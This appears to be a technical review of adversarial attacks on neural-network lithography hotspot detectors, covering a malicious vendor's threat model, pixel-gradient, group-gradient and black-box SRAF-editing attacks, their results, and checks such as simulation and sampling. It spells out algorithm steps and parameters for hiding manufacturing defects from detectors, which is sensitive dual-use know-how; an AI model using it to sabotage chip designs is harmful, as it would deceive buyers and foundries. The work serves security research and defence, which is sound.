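If the foundry regenerates the mask shapes, the vendor's edits never reach the wafer, but the buyer may still have a problem. The clips that Liu and colleagues attacked were hotspots even after Calibre had applied OPC and inserted SRAFs, so a foundry using similar software and settings could recreate much the same defective mask. The foundry's own simulation should catch the hotspot, but by then the buyer has paid for the block and built a chip around it. A dishonest vendor is therefore more likely to cause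 delay and redesign than a batch of defective chips.

This objection applies unless the insider edits the mask after the correction stage. A layout designer at a company that sends its drawings to a foundry usually has no mask to edit at that point. The scenario better fits an insider at a company that both designs and manufactures its chips, or a foundry employee who prepares mask data.

An attacker could also add shapes to the drawn circuit, where the foundry has no reason to discard them. Liu and colleagues tried this on metal layouts from the ICCAD 2012 contest. They added isolated pieces of metal that were meant to print, using four shapes found elsewhere in the data. Each piece had to be at least 45 nm from its neighbours, align with existing shapes and stay out of a 100 nm border around the clip. The team had no lithography settings for the contest data, so they couldn't confirm that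 the edited clips would still fail.

### Checks between the edit and the wafer

According to Tech Design Forum, the foundry runs a mask-rule check and an XOR check after OPC. The mask-rule check tests the geometry of the corrected mask, such as the sizes of shapes and the distances between them. A careful attacker will keep the edits within this check's limits if they know the real limits and not just the simplified ones.

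An XOR check, which marks every difference between two versions of a layout, is a bigger obstacle. Comparing the mask data with the direct output of the OPC software shows each inserted or deleted SRAF as a rectangle of the same size, even if the edit looks legitimate. This would work against an insider who edits the mask after correction, but it does little against a vendor, because the buyer has no earlier, trusted version of the block to compare.

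Simulation is the most important check. In 2018, Verma and colleagues at GlobalFoundries, a large foundry, stated that the industry found hotspots by process simulation during mask tape-out. A simulator computes the image from the mask without using the neural network, so it can still find a hotspot that an edit hides from the network. The attack leads to defective chips only if nobody simulates the edited region after the detector approves it, or if the simulation misses the defect.

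Liu and colleagues justify skipping simulation by its cost on a full chip. That argument is weaker for a purchased block, which is only part of a chip. The buyer could also simulate a random sample of the clips that the detector calls safe. If a share p of them are hidden hotspots, the chance that a sample of n clips contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of clips are hotspots, a random sample of 60 finds at least one about 95% of the time. Sampling would therefore usually catch a vendor whose block has many hotspots. It would almost never catch a saboteur who hides one hotspot among 10,000 clips, because a sample of 60 would include it only about 0.6% of the time.

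The experiments also help the attacker by having the detector judge exactly the clip the attacker edited, which a real buyer might not do. The buyer decides how to divide a complete layout into clips. Moving the clip boundaries by 50 nm would spread each SRAF differently over the 100 nm blocks of the cosine transform and change the network's inputs. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report testing whether the edits survive such a shift. A vendor could look for edits that work at many offsets, but they would probably be harder to find.

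### Screening or replacement?

Published accounts of industrial practice mostly describe machine learning as a way to decide where to simulate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fast LFD flows with pattern matching and machine learning* describes a faster version of litho-friendly design (LFD), a check that simulates how a layout will print. The faster version simulates only the regions that pattern matching or machine learning flags as likely to cause trouble, whereas traditional LFD simulates the whole layout. According to the article, engineers use the faster version on full chips and on large purchased or reusable blocks. This supports at least one premise of the vendor scenario, that simulating a large block in full takes long enough that people look for a shortcut.

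Dempsey (2020), in *Litho hotspot analysis gets machine-learning turbocharge*, reports on a project by Samsung Foundry and Mentor, the Siemens-owned company behind Calibre. On two test chips, machine learning cut the area that needed full simulation to between 1% and 5% and identified 90% of the potential problems.

Screening protects a company from false alarms, because the simulator rejects them. It doesn't protect against missed hotspots, edited or not, because they aren't simulated at this stage. Even without an attacker, the Samsung project left 10% of the potential problems outside the regions identified. A company that accepts these misses presumably relies on a later check to find them.

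Machine learning can also be used after simulation. *Machine learning assisted effective OPC verification hotspot capture* (Yin, Chew and colleagues, 2023) uses it to sort hotspots during OPC verification, the check of the corrected mask. The method reduces the number of distinct hotspots from millions to thousands, few enough for engineers to inspect under an electron microscope. A sorting error at this point could affect which hotspots engineers inspect, but it wouldn't cause anyone to skip the simulation.

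More recent evidence comes largely from companies that sell the tools. Siemens now offers a deep-learning hotspot detector, which predicts the printed dimension at a hotspot, within Calibre, the software family Liu and colleagues used as ground truth. At a 2025 event held by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, Siemens and the chip designer AMD presented related work in which a model learns from features of a design and then analyses the full chip for defects. In its promotional material for Calibre, Siemens claims its customers can detect hotspots up to 100 times faster. These accounts show that neural detection has moved beyond academic prototypes. They are weaker evidence that anyone lets a network approve a mask alone, which the most damaging version of the attack requires.

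Faster simulation could reduce the need for screening. Simulating only 1% to 5% of a layout cuts the simulation work by a factor of 20 to 100. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reported similar speed-ups, of 34 and 57 times, for OPC on graphics processors. The comparison is rough because their figures are for mask correction, not hotspot checking, and don't account for the cost of the hardware. A company could also combine both methods and save more. But if full simulation becomes fast enough to repeat after every important change, an attacker gains much less by fooling the detector.

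### The case without an attacker

Liu and colleagues present the malicious vendor as a security setting for their study but argue that the results matter more broadly for the reliability of machine learning in chip design. In several cases, adding one or two SRAFs changed the network's classification, although intuitively so few should do little to repair a hotspot. Liu and colleagues concluded that the networks had not fully learned the physics behind the labels. They expect other neural tools for chip design to have similar gaps because no training set covers every possible layout. In *Bias Busters*, they also point out that even unintentional biases in training data can cause harm after deployment.

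This argument is sound but limited. A detector that gives the wrong answer for a legal layout is wrong no matter who drew the layout or inserted the SRAFs. But the attack doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary work. Its search picks the most misleading of about 1,600 placements and then repeats the process, while ordinary correction software doesn't choose SRAFs to mislead a detector. A useful comparison would insert legal SRAFs at random and count how often the detector's verdict changes while the hotspot remains. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report this comparison, so their success rates shouldn't be read as error rates for honest designs.

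Legitimate repair work can, however, closely resemble the attack. In Yang and colleagues' diagram, clips flagged by the detector return to an earlier stage for repair, and clips that pass continue to manufacturing. Suppose an engineer or an automatic program changes the SRAFs in a flagged clip, reruns the detector, and stops as soon as the clip is classified as non-hotspot. The black-box attack does this more systematically. Some of the accepted changes will repair the hotspot, while others will only make the network misclassify it, and the detector's output is the same for both. Liu and colleagues describe the usual practice as verifying each repair with another lithography simulation. A team that used the neural detector for this step to save time could miss hotspots that its own edits had hidden from the detector.

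## Inserting features where the gradient points

An average clip has about 1,600 legal places for a new SRAF, and the attacker may need to fill several. Five SRAFs can be placed in tens of trillions of ways, too many to try. The pixel gradient method, a white-box attack that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this search by adding one SRAF at a time. For each one, it uses the detector's gradients to shortlist placements, tests those on the detector and keeps the best.

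### Getting gradients to the pixels

The detector's input is a set of 12,800 cosine coefficients. The most direct attack would therefore change those numbers until the verdict changed, then convert them back into a layout. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't work:

- Network A keeps only the 32 lowest-frequency coefficients of each block, which is too little information to reconstruct the shapes.
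- Nothing guarantees that the reconstructed layout would obey the edit rules.
- Each pixel has to be exactly 0 or 1, and it is hard to find changes to the coefficients that switch pixels fully on.

The cosine formula shows how serious the last two problems are. Raising one coefficient and transforming back adds a faint ripple to all 10,000 pixels of the block, including any inside a via or its forbidden zone. Rounding the pixels to 0 or 1 then either removes the ripple or produces different coefficients from the ones the attacker wanted.

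The team instead extended the network to take the image as input. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the pixels in a block, and a convolutional layer computes the same kind of sum, so the team wrote the transform as a convolutional layer and placed it in front of the trained detector. For coefficient K, the filter's weight at each pixel, W_K(n₁, n₂), is the product of the two cosines in the transform's formula. The filter covers 100 by 100 pixels and moves 100 pixels at a time, so it processes each block exactly once. Network A needs 32 such filters and Network B needs 36. They require no training because the formula fixes their weights. The combined network takes the full 2,000 × 2,000-pixel image and gives the same classification as the original detector.

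Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients from a network's output back to its input, now reaches the pixels. If L is the loss that the attacker wants to lower and D_K is a coefficient of the block, the gradient at a pixel is

∂L/∂I(n₁, n₂) = Σ_K (∂L/∂D_K) · W_K(n₁, n₂)

Each term multiplies the effect of a coefficient on the loss by the effect of the pixel on that coefficient.

Compressing the image therefore doesn't protect the detector from an attacker who knows how the compression works. The same approach should work for any preprocessing made up of weighted sums, including common ways of shrinking an image. The scaled-down input of Sun and colleagues' newer detector probably wouldn't prevent it either.

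### Scoring a possible SRAF

The attacker wants the network to output a probability of 1 for non-hotspot and 0 for hotspot. If P is the predicted hotspot probability, the actual outputs are 1 − P and P, so each misses its target by P. Adding the squares of the two errors gives the loss:

L = (1 − P − 1)² + P² = 2P²

The loss is 2 when the network assigns the clip a hotspot probability of 1, and 0 when it assigns a probability of 0. At the decision threshold, where P is 0.5, the loss is also 0.5.

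An attack that minimised P instead of this loss would rank the placements in the same order, because the gradient of 2P² is 4P times the gradient of P, and 4P is the same for every pixel of a given clip.

Inserting an SRAF switches on between 1,600 and 3,600 pixels at once, so the program adds up the gradients of all the pixels the SRAF would cover. The sum estimates how much the loss would change if it kept changing at its initial rate throughout the insertion. The most promising placement is the one with the most negative sum.

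A longer rectangle doesn't always score better. If the gradients at one end are positive, a shorter rectangle that leaves out those pixels has a more negative sum. But some pixels with positive gradients will usually remain, which is one reason Yang and colleagues later developed a method that weighs many insertions and removals together.

### The search loop

The attack repeats the following steps:

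1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every pixel of the current clip.
2. Slide each of the six permitted rectangles across the clip in 40 nm steps. Where the placement is legal, sum the gradients inside the rectangle. Where it is illegal, set the sum to infinity so that the program never selects it.
3. Take the 180 placements with the lowest sums. Insert each one into its own copy of the clip and run the network on that copy.
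4. Keep the SRAF that gives the lowest loss.
5. Stop if the network now labels the clip a non-hotspot. Otherwise start again from the edited clip, up to a limit of 20 insertions.

The program recomputes the gradients in each round because every insertion changes them. It also rechecks which placements are legal, since a new SRAF rules out others within 40 nm. It never removes an SRAF it has inserted, even if later insertions make it unnecessary.

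The 180 candidates are about 11% of the legal placements in an average clip. Many may be similar, because rectangles of different lengths that start at the same corner overlap heavily and probably have similar sums. If all six lengths were shortlisted at every corner, the 180 candidates would cover only 30 corners.

Liu and colleagues treat the length of the shortlist as a trade-off between speed and success. They report white-box results only for a length of 180, so it is unclear how much a shorter list would have lowered the attack's success rate.

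### Why the program tests its candidates

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but inserting an SRAF changes its pixels from 0 to 1. The first few percent of that change might lower the loss quickly, and the rest might do almost nothing. A placement with a modest gradient might also have a large effect.

The added cosine layer computes weighted sums, so a full insertion changes each coefficient by exactly the amount that the gradients imply. The estimate goes wrong in the layers that follow. A pooling step, for example, passes on only the largest of four neighbouring values, and the gradient through the other three is zero. Raising one of those three slightly doesn't change the output, but inserting a whole SRAF may raise it enough to make it the largest.

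In an example with invented numbers, the network gives a clip a hotspot probability of 0.70, which makes the loss 0.98. Candidate X has the best gradient sum on the shortlist, −0.60, and candidate Y ranks much lower with −0.30.

| Candidate | Loss estimated from the gradients | P when tested | Loss when tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Hotspot |
| Y | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.46 | Non-hotspot |

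An attacker who relied only on the gradients would insert X and then need at least one more SRAF to change the detector's classification. Testing both candidates shows that inserting Y alone is enough.

Even with testing, a round can raise the loss, because the published algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest loss without comparing it to the loss before the insertion. If all 180 candidates made the clip look more like a hotspot, the algorithm would still insert the least harmful one.

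Each round requires 181 runs of the network, one to compute the gradients and 180 to test the candidates. Testing every legal placement, as the black-box attack does, would take about 1,600 runs.

### Results on 500 hotspots

The team attacked 500 hotspots that the target network had detected correctly in the held-out test set. Each network detected about 600 of the 841 hotspots in that set, so the 500 were most of the hotspots available to attack.

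| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation success rate | 99.7% | 85.5% |
| Average number of SRAFs added | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| SRAFs sufficient for half of the successes | 4 | 7 |
| Successes that needed only one SRAF | about 13% | about 10% |
| Average area added | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Average time per clip | 8.6 s | 45.1 s |

The perturbation success rate counts every changed verdict. That includes a minority of clips in which, according to later simulation, the added SRAFs had repaired the hotspot. (For Network A, Liu and colleagues also give the number of successes as 498 out of 500, which is 99.6%. The discrepancy is too small to matter.)

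On both networks, half of the successful attacks used fewer SRAFs than the average, which was pulled up by a smaller number of clips that needed many. Dividing the added area by the number of SRAFs gives a typical length of very roughly 60 nm, well below the permitted 90 nm, so the search was not filling the clip with the largest shapes that would fit.

The clips that needed only one SRAF are the most troubling for a user of the detector. They make up about 13% of all attacked hotspots on Network A and between 8% and 9% on Network B, including those where the attack failed. For each of these clips, adding a single rectangle covering at most 0.09% of the clip reversed a correct classification.

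The attack needs little computing power. The team ran it on a desktop computer with one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. At the average speeds, an attacker could process 1,000 detected hotspots in under two and a half hours on Network A and in about twelve and a half hours on Network B.

Attacks on network B took about five times as long per clip. The larger number of SRAFs explains only part of this, because the time per added SRAF also rose, from about 1.6 to 5.4 seconds. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the difference to B's extra layers, which slow every test. Failed attacks could also have raised the average, since each runs through all 20 rounds, but the team doesn't say whether its averages include them.

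Yang and colleagues later ran the same method against another via detector, which they had trained on 34,356 clips. The detector caught 83.94% of the hotspots in their test groups before the attack. That share fell to 73.44% when they allowed one added SRAF, to 64.13% with two and to 56.06% with three.

One SRAF was therefore enough to hide about one in eight of the detected hotspots, close to the figure for Network A, and three hid about a third. The two studies share several authors, so this isn't an independent replication. But it suggests that the method's success on Network A wasn't specific to that network or due to its low accuracy, since the other detector found considerably more of the hotspots before the attack.

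### Does depth protect a detector?

Liu and colleagues suggest that Network B was harder to fool because a more complex network can learn more about what makes a hotspot. This fits the earlier research that led them to include Network B. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because the two networks were almost equally accurate before the attack. Luck in the choice of clips can't explain it either, because the attack failed on only 2 clips with Network A and on more than 70 with Network B.

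This compares only two trained networks, and they differ in more than depth. Besides its extra convolutional layers, B has a third pooling step, some wider layers, nearly twice as many weights and four more coefficients per block. Any of these could have made B harder to fool.

The random starting weights could also matter. Two networks with the same design can have different weaknesses after training, and the team reports only one trained version of each design, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the design and how much from the training run.

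The team also tested a network with the same layers as A but 160 coefficients per block, and an average of 2.9 SRAFs was enough to fool it. B's four extra coefficients are therefore unlikely to explain its resistance, since a much larger increase went with an easier attack. But the result also means that changing the input, or perhaps just retraining the network, can shift the average by nearly as much as the difference between A and B.

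Part of B's advantage may come from weaknesses in the gradient-based search rather than from what the network learned. The black-box attack, which tests every legal placement in each round, fooled B in 93.3% of cases, reducing B's lead over A from about 14 percentage points to about 6. The comparison is rough because the team ran the black-box attack on only 150 clips, but it suggests that many of B's apparently robust classifications were vulnerable to legal edits that the gradient-based shortlist had missed. This could be because gradients are a poorer guide in a deeper network, where more layers can distort the estimate.

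B may also have been more confident to start with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A typically assigned a probability of 0.7 to the hotspots it detected, and B assigned 0.9. Changing B's classifications would then probably take more SRAFs, and more attacks would reach the limit of 20, even if both networks had learned the same things about printing. Liu and colleagues don't report the probabilities before the attack, so their results can't rule this out.

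Liu and colleagues also argue in B's favour that more of its changed verdicts were correct, since simulation showed that the edits had actually repaired the hotspot. A network that had learned more about printing might well behave this way. However, the attack also added more SRAFs to the clips it used against B, which made accidental repairs more likely.

The team leaves open whether B learned a better approximation of the physics. Its results also suggest that a network doesn't need B's depth to be more robust. Network A, with its architecture unchanged, resisted the attack better than B after two rounds of retraining on edited clips.

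A fair test of depth would require training several networks at each depth, with the same inputs and layer widths and only the random starting weights varied, then attacking them all on the same clips and comparing the spread in results within each depth with the difference between depths. Liu and colleagues made a good start by training a 13-layer network that resembled A but had two more convolutional layers before each pooling step. However, they used it only to check whether edits designed to fool A also fooled other networks, and they report no direct attack on it.

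## Choosing insertions and removals together

The pixel gradient method adds one SRAF at a time and never removes any. Yang and colleagues found two faults in this. All the pixels of an inserted SRAF have to switch on together, although some may push the detector towards a hotspot prediction while others push it away. The method also misses cases where deleting an existing SRAF would mislead the detector more than any insertion.

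Their alternative, the group gradient method, is also a white-box attack. It lists legal insertions and removals, gives each a weight, adjusts all the weights at once, and then makes the edits with the highest weights.

### The problem in symbols

Let X be the image of the clip and f(X) the detector's score, which is positive for a hotspot and negative for a non-hotspot. The score is the network's raw output, before the softmax function turns it into probabilities. Each candidate edit is an image Xᵢ of the same size as the clip, with zeros everywhere except in one rectangle. Yang and colleagues fill that rectangle with +1 for an insertion and −1 for a removal, so adding Xᵢ to X carries out the edit. The weight αᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes the edit and 0 otherwise. The attacker then wants to

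minimise ‖ Σᵢ αᵢXᵢ ‖²

subject to

f( X + Σᵢ αᵢXᵢ ) < 0

αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ 1 for any two edits that conflict under the design rules

αᵢ = 0 or 1

The optimisation minimises the sum of squared pixel changes, which equals the number of pixels changed because the edits don't overlap and each changed pixel counts as 1. The detector must classify the edited mask as non-hotspot, at most one edit from each conflicting pair can be used, and each edit must be made in full or not at all.

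Searching every combination is infeasible. Yang and colleagues work with about 100 candidates per clip, which allows about 167,000 possible sets of one to three edits and more than 10³⁰ sets of any size. Each weight must also be either 0 or 1, so there is no gradient to follow. They therefore replace the problem with an easier one.

### Making the problem easier

The program enforces the design rules before the optimisation starts. It lists every existing SRAF as a candidate for removal. It then scans the clip at regular steps, draws a rectangle of random length at each position, and keeps the rectangle only if it is legal beside the existing shapes and the rectangles already kept. Any selection from the finished list is therefore DRC-clean, so the condition about conflicting pairs is unnecessary.

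This limits the attacker's options. A list of 100 leaves out most of the 1,600 or so legal placements in an average clip. An early rectangle also blocks every later one within 40 nm, however effective the later one might have been. The attacker can't shift an SRAF slightly by deleting it and inserting another in nearly the same place, because the program checks insertions against all the original shapes, including those it might remove.

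Next, the team lets each weight take any value between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.3 puts a faint grey rectangle in the image, which no mask could contain, but the grey exists only during the search. To keep the weights in range, the program adjusts an unrestricted number βᵢ for each edit and converts it with a sigmoid function:

αᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βᵢ))

A strongly negative β gives a weight near 0, and a strongly positive β gives a weight near 1.

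The team also replaces the count of changed pixels with Σᵢ αᵢ², which takes less computation because it involves about 100 weights instead of four million pixels. The saving is smaller than it sounds, since the program still has to build the combined image to run the network on it. The new measure counts edits regardless of size. Two SRAFs of 40 by 40 nm change 3,200 pixels and one of 40 by 90 nm changes 3,600, so the pair is the smaller edit by pixel count but the larger by the new measure.

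Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the new measure can make the solution, and note that the limit tightens when the edits are few and similar in size. The limit is loose even for small attacks. For three insertions chosen from candidates of 1,600 to 3,600 pixels, it is 18,000 extra pixels, although three of the largest rectangles would change only 10,800 in total.

Finally, the requirement of a non-hotspot verdict becomes a penalty. The program minimises

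L = Σᵢ αᵢ² + λ · f( X + Σᵢ αᵢXᵢ )

where λ sets how much the verdict matters compared with the number of edits.

### Two updates worked by hand

The program lowers L by gradient descent. In each round it updates every β and then λ:

βᵢ ← βᵢ − ( 2αᵢ + λ · ∂f/∂αᵢ ) · αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)

λ ← λ − f

The slope ∂f/∂αᵢ is the rate at which the hotspot score changes as αᵢ, the weight of edit i, increases. The factor αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) comes from the sigmoid and is tiny when αᵢ is close to 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues start λ at 100,000 and every β at −10, so the image is almost unchanged at first.

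Take one edit, and assume that its slope stays at −0.5. Its starting weight is 0.0000454. The term 2α is then about 0.00009, which is negligible beside λ times the slope, or −50,000. The first update is

β = −10 + 50,000 × 0.0000454 ≈ −7.7

This raises the weight to about 0.00044, still close to nothing, but the factor α(1 − α) is now almost ten times as large. The second update is

β = −7.7 + 50,000 × 0.00044 ≈ +14

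The weight is now 0.9999993, so the edit has gone from practically absent to fully switched on in one step.

It will also stay on. At β = +14 the sigmoid is so flat that a third update would move β by only about 0.03, even if other edits had changed the image and reversed the slope to +0.5. By contrast, an edit with a tenth of the original slope, −0.05, reaches only about β = −7.6 after the five useful updates that the program's six rounds allow, and its weight never exceeds 0.001.

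The starting values therefore matter a lot, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In their slides, they compare starting β values of 0, −10 and −20, and λ values of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At β = −20, the example edit would move by about 0.0001 per round and never switch on. At β = 0, every candidate would start half inserted or half removed, so the search would begin from an image very unlike the original clip.

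The update moves λ in the wrong direction. In the usual method of multipliers, λ rises while the condition is violated, which increases the penalty for violating it. Here the program subtracts f, so λ falls while the detector still predicts a hotspot. With a score of 0.6, λ drops from 100,000 to 99,999.4.

At this size the error hardly matters, because a few such steps change λ by less than a hundredth of a percent. Yang and colleagues notice that λ falls and recommend a large starting value to compensate. They add that the method then resembles ordinary minimisation with a mild penalty on large weights. The penalty is very mild, since the term that discourages extra edits is never more than 2, compared with 50,000 for the example edit. The cap on the number of edits and the stopping rule keep the attack small.

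### Turning the weights back into a mask

At the start of each round, the program runs the detector on the blended grey image. If the score is negative, it returns to the original clip and makes the edits at full strength, one at a time from the highest weight down, testing the result after each. It stops when the detector no longer classifies the clip as a hotspot or when it reaches the permitted number of edits. If the detector still classifies the clip as a hotspot, the program updates the weights and tries again in the next round.

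Yang and colleagues show one clip at each stage:

| Edits made | Score f | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6005 | Hotspot |
| 1 | 0.4984 | Hotspot |
| 2 | 0.0835 | Hotspot |
| 3 | −1.043 | Non-hotspot |

The last edit lowered the score by about 1.13, eleven times as much as the first, although the program had ranked it below the other two. The first two edits may have made it more effective. If they did not, the last edit would have changed the verdict by itself, and the others were unnecessary.

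The weights may rank the candidates poorly. Neural-network software normally rounds a weight to exactly 1 once β passes about 17, and a slope of −0.55 takes β to about 23 in the second update. Several strong candidates could then tie for first place, and the program would choose among them arbitrarily.

### Does the method correct the two faults?

It plainly corrects the second, because removals are on the list. The first is more doubtful. By the chain rule, the slope of an edit is

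∂f/∂αᵢ = Σ ( ∂f/∂X )(x, y) · Xᵢ(x, y)

where the sum runs over all pixels (x, y). For an insertion, this is the sum of the pixel gradients inside the rectangle, which is essentially what the pixel gradient method uses to draw up its shortlist. For a removal, it is the same sum with the sign reversed. One weight still controls the whole rectangle, so pixels that pull in opposite directions still cancel.

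The group gradient method also recomputes these sums while other edits are partly or fully in place. An edit that looks useful alone can lose its value when a neighbouring edit switches on, and the recomputed slopes will reflect this. With the published starting values, though, this helps only in later rounds. In the worked example, the edit switched on while its weight was still below 0.001, and if the other candidates have similar slopes, the image at that point is practically the original. Only the weaker edits, which need more rounds, are much affected by the others.

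### Results on 1,600 hotspots

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on four groups of 400 hotspot clips. Before the attack, their detector, which used the cosine-transform design, found 1,343 of the 1,600 hotspots (83.94%).

| Edits allowed | Hotspot accuracy after group gradient attack | Hotspot accuracy after pixel gradient attack | Detected hotspots hidden, group / pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
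| 1 | 61.81% | 73.44% | 26% / 13% |
| 2 | 51.31% | 64.13% | 39% / 24% |
| 3 | 45.75% | 56.06% | 45% / 33% |

The group gradient method did better than the older method in every group and at every edit limit. It hid about twice as many hotspots with one edit and about 37% more with three, so its advantage shrinks as the limit rises.

Yang and colleagues also count the adversarial examples each method produced, but these counts don't quite match the accuracies. With one edit, the fall in accuracy from 83.94% to 61.81% means that the detector missed 354 more hotspots, but the counts add up to 334. In all six pairs of figures, the count is lower by about 5 to 7%. The paper does not explain the gap. Leaving out clips in which the edit repaired the hotspot would lower the counts, but the paper reports no simulation of the edited clips. The results are therefore perturbation success rates and can't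 show how many of the hidden hotspots would still have printed badly.

Weighing edits together can't help much when the attacker may make only one, so the group method's large lead with a single edit must come mostly from other differences. Part of it probably comes from removals. The group method also draws the lengths of its insertions at random instead of using a few fixed ones, and the two programs may differ in other details. Yang and colleagues don't report a run with removals switched off, or one in which the pixel gradient method could remove SRAFs too, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

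A much simpler program would also have made a good comparison. With one edit allowed, an attacker can try each of the 100 candidate edits in turn, running the detector 100 times. This search will always find a successful edit if the list contains one, so it would do at least as well as the optimisation. Judging by the speed of Liu and colleagues' program, it would take about a second per clip.

With a limit of one edit, the group gradient method took 11.35 seconds per clip and the pixel gradient method took 7.83 seconds. Yang and colleagues describe their group method as faster than earlier approaches, which isn't true at this limit. They argue that it is faster at larger limits because the pixel gradient method needs a new search for each edit, while the group method spends most of its time on six rounds of updates regardless of how many edits are allowed.

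These times depend as much on the programs as on the methods. Liu and colleagues' original pixel gradient method took only about 1.6 seconds per added SRAF on Network A, with the same model of graphics card. The version that Yang and colleagues timed was about five times slower, on a detector of much the same design.

### A second team's results

Pan and colleagues wanted to test their defences against a strong attack, so they chose the group gradient method, which had reportedly outperformed other attacks. They used via layouts from the same source, trained a new detector on 68,565 clips, and allowed up to 20 edits per clip. On four groups of 100 hotspots, the attack lowered the undefended detector's hotspot accuracy from 74.3% to 43.8%. It hid 40.8% of the hotspots that the detector had found.

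This confirms that the attack works when another team runs it, but the figure is surprisingly low. Yang and colleagues hid 45% with only three edits, and a limit of 20 should have made the task much easier. The pixel gradient method, also with a limit of 20, fooled Network A in 99.7% of cases.

The search method may not be the cause, since the detectors and training data also differ. Pan and colleagues balanced hotspots and non-hotspots in every training batch, which may have made their network harder to fool. But the way each method updates its choices suggests another reason. The group method has six rounds to rank a fixed list of candidates, and strong edits become fixed early. The pixel gradient method can search the whole clip again after every insertion, testing 180 placements each time. It may well outperform the group method when the attacker can make many edits. Nobody has published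 a comparison of the two on the same detector beyond three edits.

Pan and colleagues support the case for removals. In one of their examples, deleting a single SRAF hid a hotspot from the undefended detector, while in another the attack needed three insertions.

### Attacks since 2021

In 2022, Pan and colleagues knew of only two gradient-based white-box attacks on hotspot detectors, the pixel gradient and group gradient methods. No new one seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have continued to work on related attacks that use other edits or have other targets.

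Shuyuan Sun of Fudan University presented a way to generate difficult clips by changing the distances between polygons. Small changes in distance can turn a hotspot into a non-hotspot or the reverse, so lithography simulation relabels each clip. The aim is to find clips close to the boundary between the two classes, where detectors tend to fail. An attacker who wants to hide a hotspot would need to keep only the clips that remain hotspots after the change.

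Much of the recent work concerns netlists, which list a circuit's gates and connections but not its layout. *NetDeTox* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a language model that rewrites small groups of gates. In 90% of test cases, it evaded graph networks that detect pirated circuits, according to the survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026).

*On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors* (Holtz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest later attack on a layout model. A congestion predictor estimates where a chip will need more wires than it has room for. Its input depends on the positions of the cells, the small standard circuits that make up a design. The attack moves a few cells so that the network predicts little or no congestion. Holtz and colleagues believed they were the first to study such weaknesses in neural tools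 for chip design, although Liu and colleagues had published their attack five years earlier.

Their edit rule guarantees that an edit won't change the correct answer. Global routing, the stage that plans the rough path of each wire, divides the chip into tiles and considers only which tile a cell is in. If every cell stays in its tile, the planned routes and the congestion measured from them stay the same, so the attacker needs no simulation afterwards to check. An SRAF edit always changes the light on the wafer, so no comparable rule can guarantee that a hotspot remains a hotspot.

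The search repeatedly moves the cells in the direction that lowers the predicted congestion, then restores the limits by returning stray cells to their tiles and undoing all but the most useful moves. Each attack runs for 100 rounds from each of five starting points and keeps the best result, whereas the group gradient method runs for six rounds from one starting point.

Moving 1% of the cells cut the average congestion score predicted by a convolutional network from 0.010 to 0.0012. When Holtz and colleagues instead moved 1% of the cells at random, as far as the tiles allowed, the score hardly changed, at 0.012. The congestion network therefore tolerated small random moves and failed only on chosen ones. The hotspot studies lack this kind of control, and a hotspot detector might respond differently to random SRAFs.

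They also tested a graph network, which was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network on the original layouts. But when the attacker could move 5% of the cells, the graph network's error grew by up to 427%, compared with 273% for the convolutional network. This result doesn't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' graph-based hotspot detector, which has a different task and design, but it is a reason to test that detector under attack before trusting its higher accuracy.

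## Attacking without seeing inside the detector

A vendor who has bought a copy of the detector, or can submit layouts to it online, cannot see its weights and so cannot compute gradients. For this attacker, Liu and colleagues proposed a simple method that tries every legal SRAF, reads the hotspot probability the detector returns for each, keeps the best one and repeats. This black-box attack fooled both networks at least as often as the gradient-guided search and used fewer SRAFs, but it took much longer.

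### The exhaustive search

This attack uses the same rectangles, grid, loss and limit of 20 SRAFs as the gradient-guided search. In each round, the attacker makes a separate copy of the clip for each legal SRAF, inserts the SRAF, computes the copy's cosine coefficients and submits them to the detector. The attacker therefore has to know how the detector compresses a clip, although a commercial tool that reads layout files would compress the clip itself.

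The search would work on any program that returns a score, whether or not it is a neural network, so a defence that only hides or distorts the gradients wouldn't stop it.

The black-box attack takes roughly 1,600 queries for each inserted SRAF, compared with 181 for the gradient-guided search. Because each clip took so long, the team ran it on only 150 hotspots.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
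| Perturbation success rate | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Average number of SRAFs added | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| SRAFs sufficient for half of the successes | 3 | 6 |
| Successes that needed only one SRAF | about 18% | about 11% |
| Average area added | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Average time per clip | 350.5 s | 677.3 s |

The figure for Network A can't be exactly right, because with 150 clips, one failure gives 99.3% and no failures give 100%. Either way, almost every attack succeeded. The figure for Network B corresponds to 140 clips.

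Multiplying the number of SRAFs by the queries per SRAF gives about 6,700 queries per clip for the black-box attack on Network A and 12,000 on Network B, seven or eight times as many as the white-box attack needed. Liu and colleagues describe the black-box attack as ten times slower, but by their timings it was 41 times slower on A and 15 times slower on B.

The program itself probably explains much of the difference. Each black-box query took 50 to 60 milliseconds on both networks, although B is larger, so most of that time must have gone on something other than running the network. A likely candidate is the cosine transform, which the white-box program runs as a layer of the network and the black-box program computes separately. An SRAF touches at most four of the clip's 400 blocks, so an attacker could save a lot of time by recomputing only those.

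Even the slow version is practical for a vendor with a copy of the detector. One desktop computer could process 1,000 detected hotspots in about four days on Network A and eight on Network B. An online service is harder to attack, because its operator would see one customer sending millions of queries, in long runs of nearly identical clips, and could limit or charge for them.

### Why less knowledge gave better results

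The attack without access to the detector's weights did better than the white-box attack, which used that access only to save time. The white-box attack discarded about 89% of the legal placements based on their gradients, sometimes including the best one. If its shortlist included every placement, the two attacks would be the same.

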